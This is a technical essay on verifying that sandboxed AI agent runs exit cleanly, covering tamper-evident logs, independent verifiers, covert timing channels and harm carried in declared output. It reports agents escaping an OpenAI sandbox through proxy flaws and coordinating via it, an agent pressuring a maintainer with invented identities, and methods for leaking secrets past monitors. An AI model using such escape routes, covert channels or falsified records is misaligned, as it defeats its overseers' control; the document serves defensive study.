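No standard lists the contents of an exit record. The fields below follow from the definition of a clean exit.

| Field | Question it answers | Who should write it |
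| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity of the run | Which run was this, and on whose authority did it act? | The program that launches the run |
| Image and policy hashes | What software ran, and under which rules? | The launcher, backed by attestation if available |
| Proof that the seal was active | Did the rules work during this run? | The testing program and the target it tried to reach |
| Coverage manifest | Where did anyone look? | The operator, before the run |
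| Effects observed | What did the run do, or try to do, outside? | The mediator |
| State before and after | What is different now? | A program outside the runtime, and each service |
| Carriers closed | Can anything still act for the run? | The host for processes, the issuer for tokens, each service for its own jobs |
| Gaps | What evidence is missing? | Whoever assembles the record |
| Verdict | Was the exit clean, not clean or indeterminate? | A separate verifier |
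| Signature | Who vouches for the record, and has it changed since? | The verifier, with a key the agent can't reach |

The policy hash should cover the declared output and the coverage manifest as well as the access rules, so that nobody can change either of them unnoticed after the run.

To show that the runtime was sealed, the record needs the results of probes made during the run. A line that reads "sandbox: on" is very weak evidence. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a similar case at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. An early version of the IETF's attestation token format had a field in which a device stated its own security level, and the working group removed it because such a statement proves nothing.

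For the effects, Jing cites compliance guidance to record the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and its sensitivity, the operation, the policy decision and the time. The guidance also recommends writing each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end, which matters for an agent that may be killed before it finishes.

The gaps field is easy to forget because most logging software records only what it observed. Assay, a sandboxing tool based on Landlock, comes closer to what an exit record needs. Its *ADR-035* (2026) describes a profile that the tool can produce of a run, with the file operations, the programs executed and any "containment degradations", which are presumably restrictions the tool could not fully apply, for instance because the kernel was too old. If an exit record left these out, a weak seal would look the same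 as a strong one.

### Why the process must not write its own record

When an agent reports on itself, "the witness is also the suspect" (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). An agent that has done something forbidden could leave it out of its record. An honest agent can also be wrong about what it did, for example if a command returns exit code 0 without having worked. Signing the record solves neither problem, because a signature only shows which key produced the record, and a compromised runtime still has its key.

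The harness, the software that runs the agent's control loop, has the same conflict of interest. *Hearsay* (2026) assumes that the harness may omit, invent or alter entries. But the harness has to call the model, so a process outside its control can log every request and reply. A program then compares this log with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the outside log is an omission, and anything that appears only in the harness's record is an invention or a rewrite. Short lists of exceptions cover text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

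The program makes this comparison because people judged runs no better with the outside log than without it. Most of what they cited from the log was the agent's own words. The log proves that the agent produced them, but they may still be false.

Zhao invented a teaching example with three sets of records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records agree. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the approved file to the approved address at 10:02:15. For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server recorded no approval. Someone reading only the agent's log could easily conclude that a person had properly approved both.

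The verdict needs an independent writer too. The IETF's architecture for remote attestation separates the party that produces evidence from the party that appraises it and the party that relies on the result. An exit record can follow the same division if it contains enough evidence for a reader to work out the verdict without trusting the verifier.

### How a log reveals tampering

Even an independent mediator has to protect its log from later changes. The usual method is a hash chain, as in Airlock's log. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is a hash function, the log stores with each entry

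*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *h*₀ is the hash of a fixed starting value. An altered entry no longer matches its stored hash, and correcting that hash breaks the next link. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small working version, with a verifier that recomputes the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds sequence numbers, so its verifier can tell whether an entry is missing, altered or attached to the wrong predecessor.

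Anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recompute a plain hash chain to match. A chain that mixes a secret key into each hash is harder to forge. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain with 100 attempts each at altering, deleting and reordering entries, forging a hash, and splicing in a forged entry with a matching link. The verifier detected all 500. The logs had only ten entries each, and the simulated attacker didn't know the key. An attacker who takes over the program that writes the log would probably get the key too.

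Storing some of the hashes elsewhere protects against this. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) requires a log to pass a series of tampering tests, and expects it to detect a completely rebuilt chain only if an outside party holds an earlier hash. That hash could be kept with a timestamping service, in write-once storage or in a public log. Airlock uses Microsoft's ledger for this. The outside party should be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator also runs the append-only log, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

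Cutting off the end of a log is a different kind of tampering, because every link in the shorter chain is still correct. Regular heartbeat entries like Airlock's help reveal it. If the run lasted until 10:40, a log that stops at 10:31 is missing entries. The mediator should also write a closing entry, so a normal end looks different from a crash or a deletion.

| What happened to the log | What reveals it |
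| --- | --- |
| Somebody changed an entry | A hash mismatch |
| Somebody swapped two entries | A hash mismatch and sequence numbers out of order |
| Somebody deleted an entry from the middle | A missing sequence number and a broken link |
| Somebody cut off the end | Missing heartbeats, no closing entry, or a later hash held outside |
| Somebody rebuilt the whole log | An earlier hash held outside |
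| The mediator never recorded an event | Nothing in the log |

Tamper-evident logs can still allow privacy. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers hashes of sensitive content instead of the content itself. An operator can therefore erase the content after a set period, log the erasure, and still verify the whole chain.

These methods are well understood but rare in agent software. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from 0 (anyone can change an entry unnoticed) to 3 (digitally signed), and finds that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any such protection.

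### An intact log can be incomplete

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest. A log assigns sequence numbers as it writes entries, so an event that never reaches the log leaves no gap in the numbers. Jing's log lost records when several programs wrote at once, and a hash chain built from the surviving records could still have been valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with publication on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal because its system protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives all of them.

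The remedy is a second record with a different writer. Suppose the mediator logged 14 requests to a code host, but the code host logged 15 with the same credential. One request may have bypassed the mediator, or somebody else may have used the credential. Either way, the operator knows there is a discrepancy to explain. Zhao proves within a formal model that nobody can support a claim about every action without an independent record that covers all of them.

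Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence. One properly authenticated email that broke the rule disproves the firm's claim even if half the other records are missing. But if the violation is a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant time. In Zhao's example, the authorisation server lost an hour of records in a storage migration. No surviving record contains an approval for an email sent in that hour, but the correct verdict is "undecidable" because the approval may have been among the lost records.

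### Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) try to ensure completeness through the system's design. They divide the mediator's work among three components. The Gateway allows or denies each action the agent proposes, the Effector carries out allowed actions, and the Recorder keeps a signed log. An execution consists of a contract *C* (what the agent may do, and until when), a trace *T* of recorded events, and a replay context *R*, which holds the software versions and outside inputs needed to reconstruct the run.

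A validator checks that the data is well formed and that five rules, called invariants, hold.

| Invariant | What the validator checks |
| --- | --- |
| *I*₁ | The trace starts with a signed permission under a contract that was valid and unrevoked, and every effect descends from it |
| *I*₂ | Every effect has an earlier signed Gateway decision that allowed that type of action, and the contract was still valid |
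| *I*₃ | No event that descends from a denial has an effect |
| *I*₄ | The hash links, signatures and order of the entries are correct |
| *I*₅ₐ | The recorded software versions, policy, tool definitions, random seeds and captured inputs match *R* |

If all the checks succeed, the system issues a signed certificate. Each invariant concerns the records and stands in for a guarantee about the real world. For example, *I*₃ stands in for the guarantee that a denied action had no lasting effect. If the agent is denied a share purchase and the trace then shows a purchase, *I*₃ fails. But if the agent makes the purchase by a route the trace doesn't cover, *I*₃ holds even though the guarantee is broken.

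The main theorem limits how often this can happen. In simplified form, the probability that an attacker obtains a valid proof for an execution that broke a guarantee is at most

ε(cryptography) + ε(trace) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock).

The cryptography term is the chance that a signature is forged or that two different pieces of data have the same hash, and stronger cryptography can make it negligible. The other terms are the chances that an effect is missing from the trace, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the Recorder's clock went backwards. These depend on how well people build and operate the system. If one run in 1,000 has an effect missing from the trace, the bound can't be lower than 0.001, however long the keys are.

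This separation is the paper's most useful idea for exit records, because it keeps a strong signature from obscuring weaknesses in the deployment. But the formula leaves out some risks. Rhodes and Kang assume that nobody has compromised the Gateway's or Recorder's signing key, and the theorem doesn't apply if somebody has. They also give no estimates for the three deployment terms, so an operator has to measure them before the formula can give a probability.

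They support the trace assumption with a lemma. Suppose that:

1. Within a declared boundary, nobody can make a lasting change without the Effector's credentials.
2. Before each change, the Effector sends an entry to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

Every lasting change inside the boundary then has to go through the Effector, which can't make the change until the Recorder has sealed an entry. The trace is therefore complete within the boundary. This is a strong reason to give an agent placeholders instead of real credentials, as Airlock and Claude Code can do. Doing so makes the log better evidence as well as limiting theft.

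The argument fails if a credential leaks. It also doesn't cover changes that need no credential, such as commenting on a website that accepts anonymous comments, so the seal has to block those separately. The declared boundary serves the same purpose as a coverage manifest, and it may not include a job that another company's server starts later.

Rhodes and Kang built a single-machine prototype and injected two kinds of fault, with 10,000 trials of each. In the first, the Effector made a change without a Gateway decision. The second altered, reordered or deleted events in the trace. The validator rejected every faulty trace and no sound ones. Rhodes and Kang say this shows that the mechanism works as designed, not that it is secure, since the invariants reject such traces by construction. The validator reads only the records, so the test could not cover the most worrying case, an effect that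 never entered the trace.

The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution. A typical eight-event trace compressed to about 1.1 KB, though the captured inputs could add ten to a hundred times as much.

### Matching changes to actions in both directions

Because the Effector writes each entry before it acts, a complete trace may contain entries for actions that never happened. The Effector could crash after receiving the acknowledgement but before acting, or the outside service could refuse the change. An exit record therefore also needs a check that each recorded action happened.

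Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes one for testing "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that agents load. Let Δ be the changes observed in a chosen set of files or other objects, and *S* the actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. A run passes if

Δ = *S*,

when both are lists of operations and their targets, and repeated items count separately. Metere calls this a biconditional because every change must have a matching action and every action a matching change.

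| What happened | Δ | *S* | Pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deleted old.log with approval | delete old.log | delete old.log | Yes |
| The agent bypassed the approval step | delete old.log | nothing | No |
| The log contains a deletion that never happened | nothing | delete old.log | No |
| An approved deletion removed the wrong file | delete new.log | delete old.log | No |
| The agent wrote false figures to an approved file | write report.txt | write report.txt | Yes |

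As the last row shows and Metere acknowledges, the comparison doesn't include what the agent wrote. Adding a hash of the approved content could fix this if the content is known in advance. The check also misses data that the agent only reads and leaks, and it can confuse the agent's change with somebody else's change to the same file. If Δ comes only from comparing the state before and after, two approved edits to one file may look like a single change, so the comparison needs a rule for repeated edits.

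Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs with 10 to 200 files and 2 to 8 agents. Some runs were sound, and the rest each contained one of four injected faults: a bypassed gate, a forged entry, a silent failure or a wrong target. There were no false alarms and no missed faults. As with Proof of Execution, the comparison is designed to detect exactly these kinds of faults, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

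In a less artificial test, models from ten families generated 9,724 requests, about half of them adversarial. A runtime that combined the criterion with a scanner for leaked data caught 76.3% of the adversarial requests and blocked no legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests that the models had failed to make harmful, such as refusals and malformed text, and reports that the runtime caught every request that contained a fault. That last result depends on correctly identifying which adversarial requests contained a fault.

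This check is a good test of whether the "effects observed" and "state before and after" fields agree, but passing it is not enough for a clean exit. If an agent made ten approved changes and the log recorded all ten, Δ equals *S* even if only one of them was declared output. The check also doesn't show whether the agent's token is still valid.

### Existing formats for actions and model calls

Several recent formats could supply parts of an exit record. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, designed theirs for agents that manage cloud systems. An agent proposes a change, such as opening a firewall port, and a gate issues a signed certificate if the policy allows it. A broker checks the certificate, makes the change with its own credentials and writes an outcome record,

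*O* = (certificate, status, time, hash of the state afterwards, result, broker's signature).

The certificate contains a hash of the evidence behind the decision, and that evidence can include the system's earlier configuration. A reader can therefore trace a change back to its approval and compare the system's state before and after the change. But each record covers a single action and has no field for pending work.

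He and Yu ran 500 proposals through a prototype five times on one workstation, targeting mock cloud services. The prototype chose the same type of review as human experts in 96.8% of cases and allowed unsafe actions in 0.4%. The reported results cover approvals, speed and storage, but don't show whether the hash in an outcome record would match the state of a real cloud system.

Sokolov links a signed record of an agent's action, its authorisation and its outcome to hardware attestation. When the action finishes, the system hashes the outcome together with a fresh random number from the verifier. A TPM then signs this hash along with its measurements of the machine's software. If anyone later substitutes a different outcome, its hash won't match the one the TPM signed.

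The reader gets one verdict on the action (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and one on the platform (attested, contested or expired). "Authorised, contested" means that the log looks fine but the machine was not running the software the operator claimed. Sokolov tested four cases with a software imitation of a TPM. The verifier marked a good record as attested, one with a changed model measurement as contested, and a replayed one as expired, and it rejected a forged outcome. The model measurement was a placeholder, and Sokolov describes the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility, not a hardware guarantee.

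Tsyrulnikov's AIR covers a single call to a model inside a confidential environment. Its receipt contains hashes of the model, the request and the response, a hash of the attestation document, and details such as the time and a sequence number. The most helpful part for exit records is a table that sorts these fields by how a reader could confirm them. Someone who has the original request can hash it and compare. The software measurements count as evidence only after the reader has checked them against the attestation document. For the time and sequence number, the reader has to trust the software that signed the receipt. Exit records could label their fields the same way, so that readers don't trust every signed field equally.

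AIR doesn't prove that a response came from the model, that anyone deleted the data, or that the set of receipts is complete. A public log doesn't reveal receipts that nobody submitted. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a rule, such as requiring that every receipt be submitted or that each session include a list of all its receipts.

| Work | What it covers | How people have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
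| Proof of Execution | One run | Prototype on one machine, 20,000 injected faults |
| Metere's two-way criterion | One run | 27,000 simulated runs and 9,724 requests written by models |
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | One action | 2,500 approval attempts with imitation targets |
| Sokolov's combined record | One action | Four cases on an imitation TPM |
| AIR | One model call | 19 test receipts, and runs on three cloud platforms |
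| Assay's evidence profile | One run | The tool exists, but the design record for its use with agents is a proposal and reports no tests |

Of the six formats, only AIR has reported runs on real confidential hardware, and only its version for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves fully checks that the signing key belongs to the attested software. AIR is also an individual's draft, not an IETF standard. None of the six formats contains all ten fields of an exit record, and their tests come from their own designers.

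### One task with three endings

Suppose an operator asks an agent to update a software library that a program depends on. The only declared output is update.patch, a file containing the proposed change. The agent may download packages and use a shared cache of earlier downloads. In the third run, it may also call another company's compatibility-testing service.

In all three exit records, the image and policy hashes match the approved ones, no probe got out during the run, and the mediator's log has no missing numbers or heartbeats. Each record also shows that the control group was empty at 14:20 and that the issuer confirmed at 14:21 that it had revoked the agent's token. The verdicts depend on the remaining fields.

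| Field | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage manifest | Workspace, processes, cache, package registry, token | The same | The same, plus the testing service |
| Effects observed | Three downloads | Three downloads and a write to the cache | Three downloads and one request to the testing service |
| State before and after | update.patch is new | update.patch is new, and one older package in the cache has a different hash | update.patch is new; state of the testing service unknown |
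| Carriers closed | All | All | All except the testing service, which can't list unfinished work |
| Gaps | None | None | No evidence about pending work at the testing service |
| Verdict | Clean | Not clean | Indeterminate |

The only change in Run 1 is the declared patch. The package registry needs no separate fence because the mediator allowed only downloads, which leave no work there.

Run 2 is not clean, even though the seal worked and the policy allowed the agent to write to the cache, because the agent's changes there weren't part of its declared output. No other program could write to the cache during the run, so the altered package is attributable to this agent. The record doesn't show whether the alteration is malicious, but the verdict doesn't depend on that.

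Nothing in Run 3 suggests a problem, but the testing service may have scheduled a job for the next morning, and it has no way to list such jobs, block them or enforce a time limit on them. The mediator's log shows only that it received the request. If the operator had left the service out of the manifest, only the mediator's entry for that request would have distinguished this record from the one for Run 1. A verifier should therefore compare the manifest with the list of services the policy allowed, and refuse to call a run clean if any of them is missing from the manifest.

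If one run had both the altered package and the unanswered question about the testing service, the verdict would be "not clean", because one proven side effect is enough. Better evidence from the service could not change that verdict.

If the operator later repairs the cache from Run 2 or gets a full list of jobs from the service in Run 3, they should issue a new signed record that contains the new evidence and the hash of the old record. No one should edit the original record, because another run may have installed the altered package before the repair, and someone may have relied on the earlier verdict.

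## What can clean-exit evidence not show?

Run 1 of the library update received its clean verdict based on a manifest of five items. Suppose the agent had also found a secret in the source code and signalled it to another program on the same machine by making the processor busy and idle in a pattern. The workspace, processes, cache, package registry and token would look the same, and so would every field of the exit record.

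The problem is more general than this trick. Let *O*(*x*) be everything that anyone observed about run *x*, and *V* the rule that turns observations into a verdict. For any two runs *a* and *b*,

if *O*(*a*) = *O*(*b*), then *V*(*O*(*a*)) = *V*(*O*(*b*)).

If *a* was clean and *b* had a side effect on an unobserved channel, the verifier must either call both runs clean, which is false for *b*, or call neither clean. Stronger signatures or a more intelligent verifier wouldn't help, because the observations would be the same. Zhu and Wang's proof about services that can't report pending work is one case of this argument.

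A clean verdict applies only to effects within the coverage manifest. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an effect outside the manifest, and these effects are independent of anything inside it. After a clean verdict, the chance of such an effect is still one in 1,000.

### Closing channels in advance

An operator doesn't have to observe a path that doesn't exist. Let *K* be all the channels through which a run could affect the outside world, *Q* those that the operator has closed, and *M* those that somebody observes. A clean verdict covers everything only if

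*K* ⊆ *Q* ∪ *M*.

Blocking a channel removes the need to monitor it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's AI red team considers mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking file writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The third is included because hooks, skills and local tool settings often run outside the sandbox. An operator who applies all three no longer has to search the internet for uploads or the user's home folder for altered startup files.

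This reply largely succeeds and is the main reason to seal a runtime. But the operator still needs evidence that each channel is closed. Nobody has a complete list of *K*, and a channel that nobody has thought of is in neither *Q* nor *M*.

Most tasks also need at least one open path, and the software on that path can have flaws. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how this happened at OpenAI. The agents' only permitted route to the network was Artifactory, a proxy that supplies software packages. By late May they had found a chain of previously unknown flaws in it that gave them access to the internet. They also used the proxy as a message board to divide up work. A manifest based on the intended design would have listed the proxy as a source of packages, and a check of the packages the agents downloaded would have missed both the internet access and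 the messages.

### Timing and shared hardware

A covert channel needs something that the process can affect and an outsider can measure. Timing often works. An agent that is allowed to download packages can send a 0 by waiting one second before a request and a 1 by waiting two, and whoever runs the registry can read the message from the gaps. The mediator's log contains only permitted requests. Its timestamps also contain the message, but the gaps look random if the agent encrypts the message first.

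Information can leak through shared hardware even without a request. In the altered version of Run 1, the other program only has to detect when its own work slows down. This is the last leak on Lampson's list, and none of it passes through the mediator.

Even a slow channel can carry a valuable secret. At one bit a second, an eight-hour run can send 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 bits, or 3,600 bytes.

| What leaks | Size | Time at one bit a second |
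| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 256 seconds (just over 4 minutes) |
| About 600 words of English | 3,600 bytes | 8 hours |
| A database | 1 gigabyte | about 250 years |

Noise slows the channel down. If the sender transmits *r* bits a second and the receiver misreads each one with probability *p*, Shannon's theory of communication puts the highest reliable rate at

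*r* × (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Here *H* is entropy, not a hash function. With 11% of the bits wrong, the rate falls by about half and the key takes roughly 512 seconds. The rate reaches zero only when *p* is 1/2, where the receiver could do as well by guessing.

Removing the channel altogether would mean that outsiders observe exactly the same things whatever the secret is. Goguen and Meseguer gave a strict definition of this property, noninterference, in 1982. Few useful programs can satisfy it. A password check, for example, has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords. For an agent, the operator would need dedicated hardware and requests whose timing doesn't depend on anything the agent knows, so limiting the channel's rate is more realistic.

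Suppose the mediator releases at most one request a minute, always at the start of the minute, and an outsider can see only whether a request went out. An eight-hour run has 480 slots and therefore 2⁴⁸⁰ possible patterns, so the timing can carry at most 480 bits (60 bytes). The agent waits about half a minute for each request. Sending a dummy request in every empty slot, as in Lampson's masking, would reduce the timing channel to zero, but the agent could still send information through the processor and the contents of its requests.

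A tester can also measure a channel by writing both the sender and the receiver and counting how many bits arrive correctly. This gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity, since an attacker may find a better encoding. An operator who wants to promise that no more than 60 bytes escaped needs an upper bound, which has to come from the design.

Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, closes some of the channels between the agent and the host. It removes shared memory and keeps the agent VM's direct calls to the hypervisor from reaching the host. However, the host still emulates some hardware registers, such as those that describe the attached devices, and sees each access to them. An agent that colludes with the host could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses, or signal through performance counters and competition for shared hardware. If each access conveyed one byte, 32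 accesses could carry a 256-bit key. Limiting only the timing of accesses would therefore leave open the much faster channel through their values.

Rate limits protect databases well but are less effective for keys, because an attacker can use part of a key to find the rest. Someone who has 200 bits of a 256-bit key needs to try only 2⁵⁶ possibilities for the remaining bits, which is feasible with enough hardware. Several runs that each leak a little can also leak the whole key together. Placeholder credentials are safer because they keep keys out of the runtime.

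### Harm carried by the declared output

The declared output is a much larger channel than any of these. A 50-kilobyte PDF contains 400,000 bits, which would take more than four and a half days to send at one bit a second. The output is also permitted to leave the runtime, so hiding a secret in it creates no side effect.

Clean-exit evidence also does not show that a run's output is safe, which needs a separate check. Output can cause harm after the run, when someone installs a patch or believes a report. In the library update, update.patch could contain a back door and the exit would still be clean, because the patch is what the operator allowed the run to leave behind. Counting a malicious patch as a carrier because it can act after the run would require the exit check to predict everything that any code or text might cause once somebody uses it, and hardly any run that produces code could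 then get a clean verdict.

Other safeguards also do not cover whether an agent's output is correct. NVIDIA's guidance leaves out inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude correctness from Airlock's guarantees.

An attack on TanStack, a web development project, shows that harm can occur hours after its cause and in a different process. According to the security company Akamai, the attackers proposed a change to the project, which triggered an automated job that could write to the project's build cache. Their code altered the cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged a legitimate change, and the normal release process loaded the altered cache and ran the attackers' code. The code took tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for credentials to publish packages.

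The malicious release passed validation under SLSA, a standard for signed statements about how software was built. The statement was true, because the usual process had built the release, but it gave no protection. An exit record for a build agent could also be accurate and give no protection.

Output can also harm the person who views it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxing, describes a flaw that Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT's previews of web pages. A previewed page ran in a sandboxed frame, but it could send a message to a maths keyboard in the surrounding ChatGPT page, and the keyboard inserted whatever the message contained. The attack then opened an unsandboxed frame and loaded a script through YouTube, one of the few sites that ChatGPT's rules allowed. A signed-in user who opened a shared link could lose private data. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

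### Review, restricted formats and sealed tests

A person can sometimes catch harmful output before it acts. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a UK AI Security Institute report on 122 runs of a single test. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused. The code wasn't declared output, but it reached the maintainer in the same form as any other proposed patch.

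One success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such code, and a reviewer can read every line of a script and still miss the harm. Willison reports an attack on Claude Code by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher. Claude unpacks an archive and runs Python code that imports base64, a standard module. That module imports struct, and Python loads struct.py from the archive instead of the real module. Rehberger claims this works 80% of the time. The harm comes from a file whose name doesn't appear in the script, so a reviewer has to examine the whole folder.

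A restricted format removes some dangers before anyone reviews the output. The operator could replace summary.pdf with twelve monthly sales figures, each a whole number from 0 to 999,999. A program can reject anything else, including scripts and links. There are 10⁶ values for each figure, so the table can carry at most

12 × log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 239 bits.

That is far less than 400,000, but still enough for most of an encryption key. The format also can't ensure that the figures are true. A false sales total can fit the format, and the company may order too much stock because of it. To catch this, somebody has to recalculate the total from the source data, as with Liu's certificates.

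For code, the operator can run the output in a second sealed runtime with decoy credentials and watch what it does. This works well against a patch that misbehaves immediately. It works badly against one that waits for a particular date, or that recognises the test environment. If the code acts only when it receives one specific 64-bit number, a million tests with different numbers have a chance of

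10⁶ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

of triggering it. TanStack's attackers needed only an eight-hour wait, and many tests are shorter than that. Running the patch permanently in a sealed runtime would be safer, because the seal would still be there when the code finally acted. A library that many other programs install can't easily stay in one.

### Effects that remain and records that lie

Evidence can't undo what a process has already done. With an accurate record of a leaked password, the operator knows which password to change, but whoever received it may already have used it. A record also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. The company responded on July 4 and 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy, and even then it rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been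 public for weeks.

The record may also be false, because an attacker who controls the trusted computing base can get a false record signed. Green writes that by July 19 the agents had administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster and were reading secrets stored in the cloud. If those secrets had included the signing key for exit records, the agents could have put a valid signature on a false record of a clean run.

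Separate signers make this harder. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each of three signers, the chance of compromising all three is one in a million. If all three run the same kernel with the same flaw, that chance could be close to 1%. An outside ledger such as Airlock's preserves a record of what was true before a takeover, but a verifier also needs an authentic and current view of that ledger. An old copy would omit the latest entries, which may be the ones that matter.

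Outsiders also have difficulty checking clean-exit evidence because the operator usually decides how much of it to publish. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their incidents plausible but hard for the public to verify. He understands why a company might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, but he thinks that more people looking at a system find more of its problems. An exit record that only its operator can read is similarly hard for the public to verify.

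### Is sealing enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published his essay on September 30 and describes his role in it as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He recounts that OpenAI's team ignored a warning and left a known flaw unfixed, which suggests that competent security work would have helped a great deal. But the agents also got out through flaws nobody knew about, in the one path that had to stay open.

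In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that passed instructions to one another through a shared store of software packages, changing how the recipients behaved. Green compares this to a computer worm, which needs something that takes over an agent and an agent that passes it on. Personal agents that read and write email, Slack messages and shared documents would supply both. Each agent could stay inside its sandbox throughout, since its user allows it to send email. Every run in a chain could therefore end with a clean verdict while the instructions kept spreading in declared output.

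People who think sealing is enough for many tasks can point out that the seals that failed in 2026 were poor. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says that basic, well-known practices would have stopped these incidents, at least at the level of capability models had about three months earlier. Thomas Ptacek, another security specialist, goes further in a comment Willison quotes, saying he believes that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape a sandbox like OpenAI's and break into most networks. If he is right, the escape reflected a weak sandbox more than an exceptional model.

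TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, likewise argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. It recommends a public taxonomy that scores the strength of each of a sandbox's seven layers. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the process can ignore it, 2 if the process can't bypass it but the operator can change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. There is a further grade for structural barriers. These scores would make sandboxes easier to compare, but they grade the kind of enforcement, and an unknown kernel flaw could defeat a layer that is correctly scored 3.

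The case for sealing is much stronger when the task needs little access. A program that adds up invoices needs only a copy of the invoices and somewhere to write the total. The operator can block all network access, withhold all credentials, limit the run to a few seconds and recalculate the total. Even a far more capable model could do little under those conditions beyond exploiting flaws in the boundary or signalling covertly for a few seconds.

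*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine often enough to convince the tester that such machines expose too much software to attack. The tester noted that even a virtual display adds to this exposure. The result doesn't directly apply to a microVM with only a few simple devices, but it weakens the assumption that a separate kernel is enough. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports a concern from AI safety researchers that agents may learn to reason covertly, which would make their transcripts less useful as evidence.

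Access is the harder problem, because a perfect boundary doesn't solve it. In Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, says that an agent organising a birthday party needs the user's contacts, calendar, credit card and browser, and perhaps their private messages. Her opponent, Neil Chilson, replies that agents can also protect privacy, for instance by removing people from data brokers' lists, and that developers will improve them through use. Neither point makes the agent easier to seal. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. A sandbox that checked only the destination would have allowed every call.

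Anthropic describes the same trend in its own use of Claude. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a single failure could now do more damage. If failures become half as likely but four times as damaging, the expected damage doubles.

| Task | What it needs | Is a seal enough? |
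| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up invoices | A copy of the invoices | Probably, if someone recalculates the total |
| Write a sales summary | A copy of the sales data | For containing the run, but readers still need to check the figures |
| Update a software library | Source code and a package registry | No, because the patch will run elsewhere |
| Organise a party | Contacts, calendar, card and browser | No, because most of the possible harm is within its permissions |

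The dispute is therefore mostly about which tasks people will give to agents. Sabin (*Forget the sandbox*, 2026) reports that the security industry is already looking beyond traditional sandboxes. She quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants contained systems with observable behaviour and testable limits. For the party planner, those limits would have to cover how much it may spend and whom it may contact, as well as which websites it can reach.
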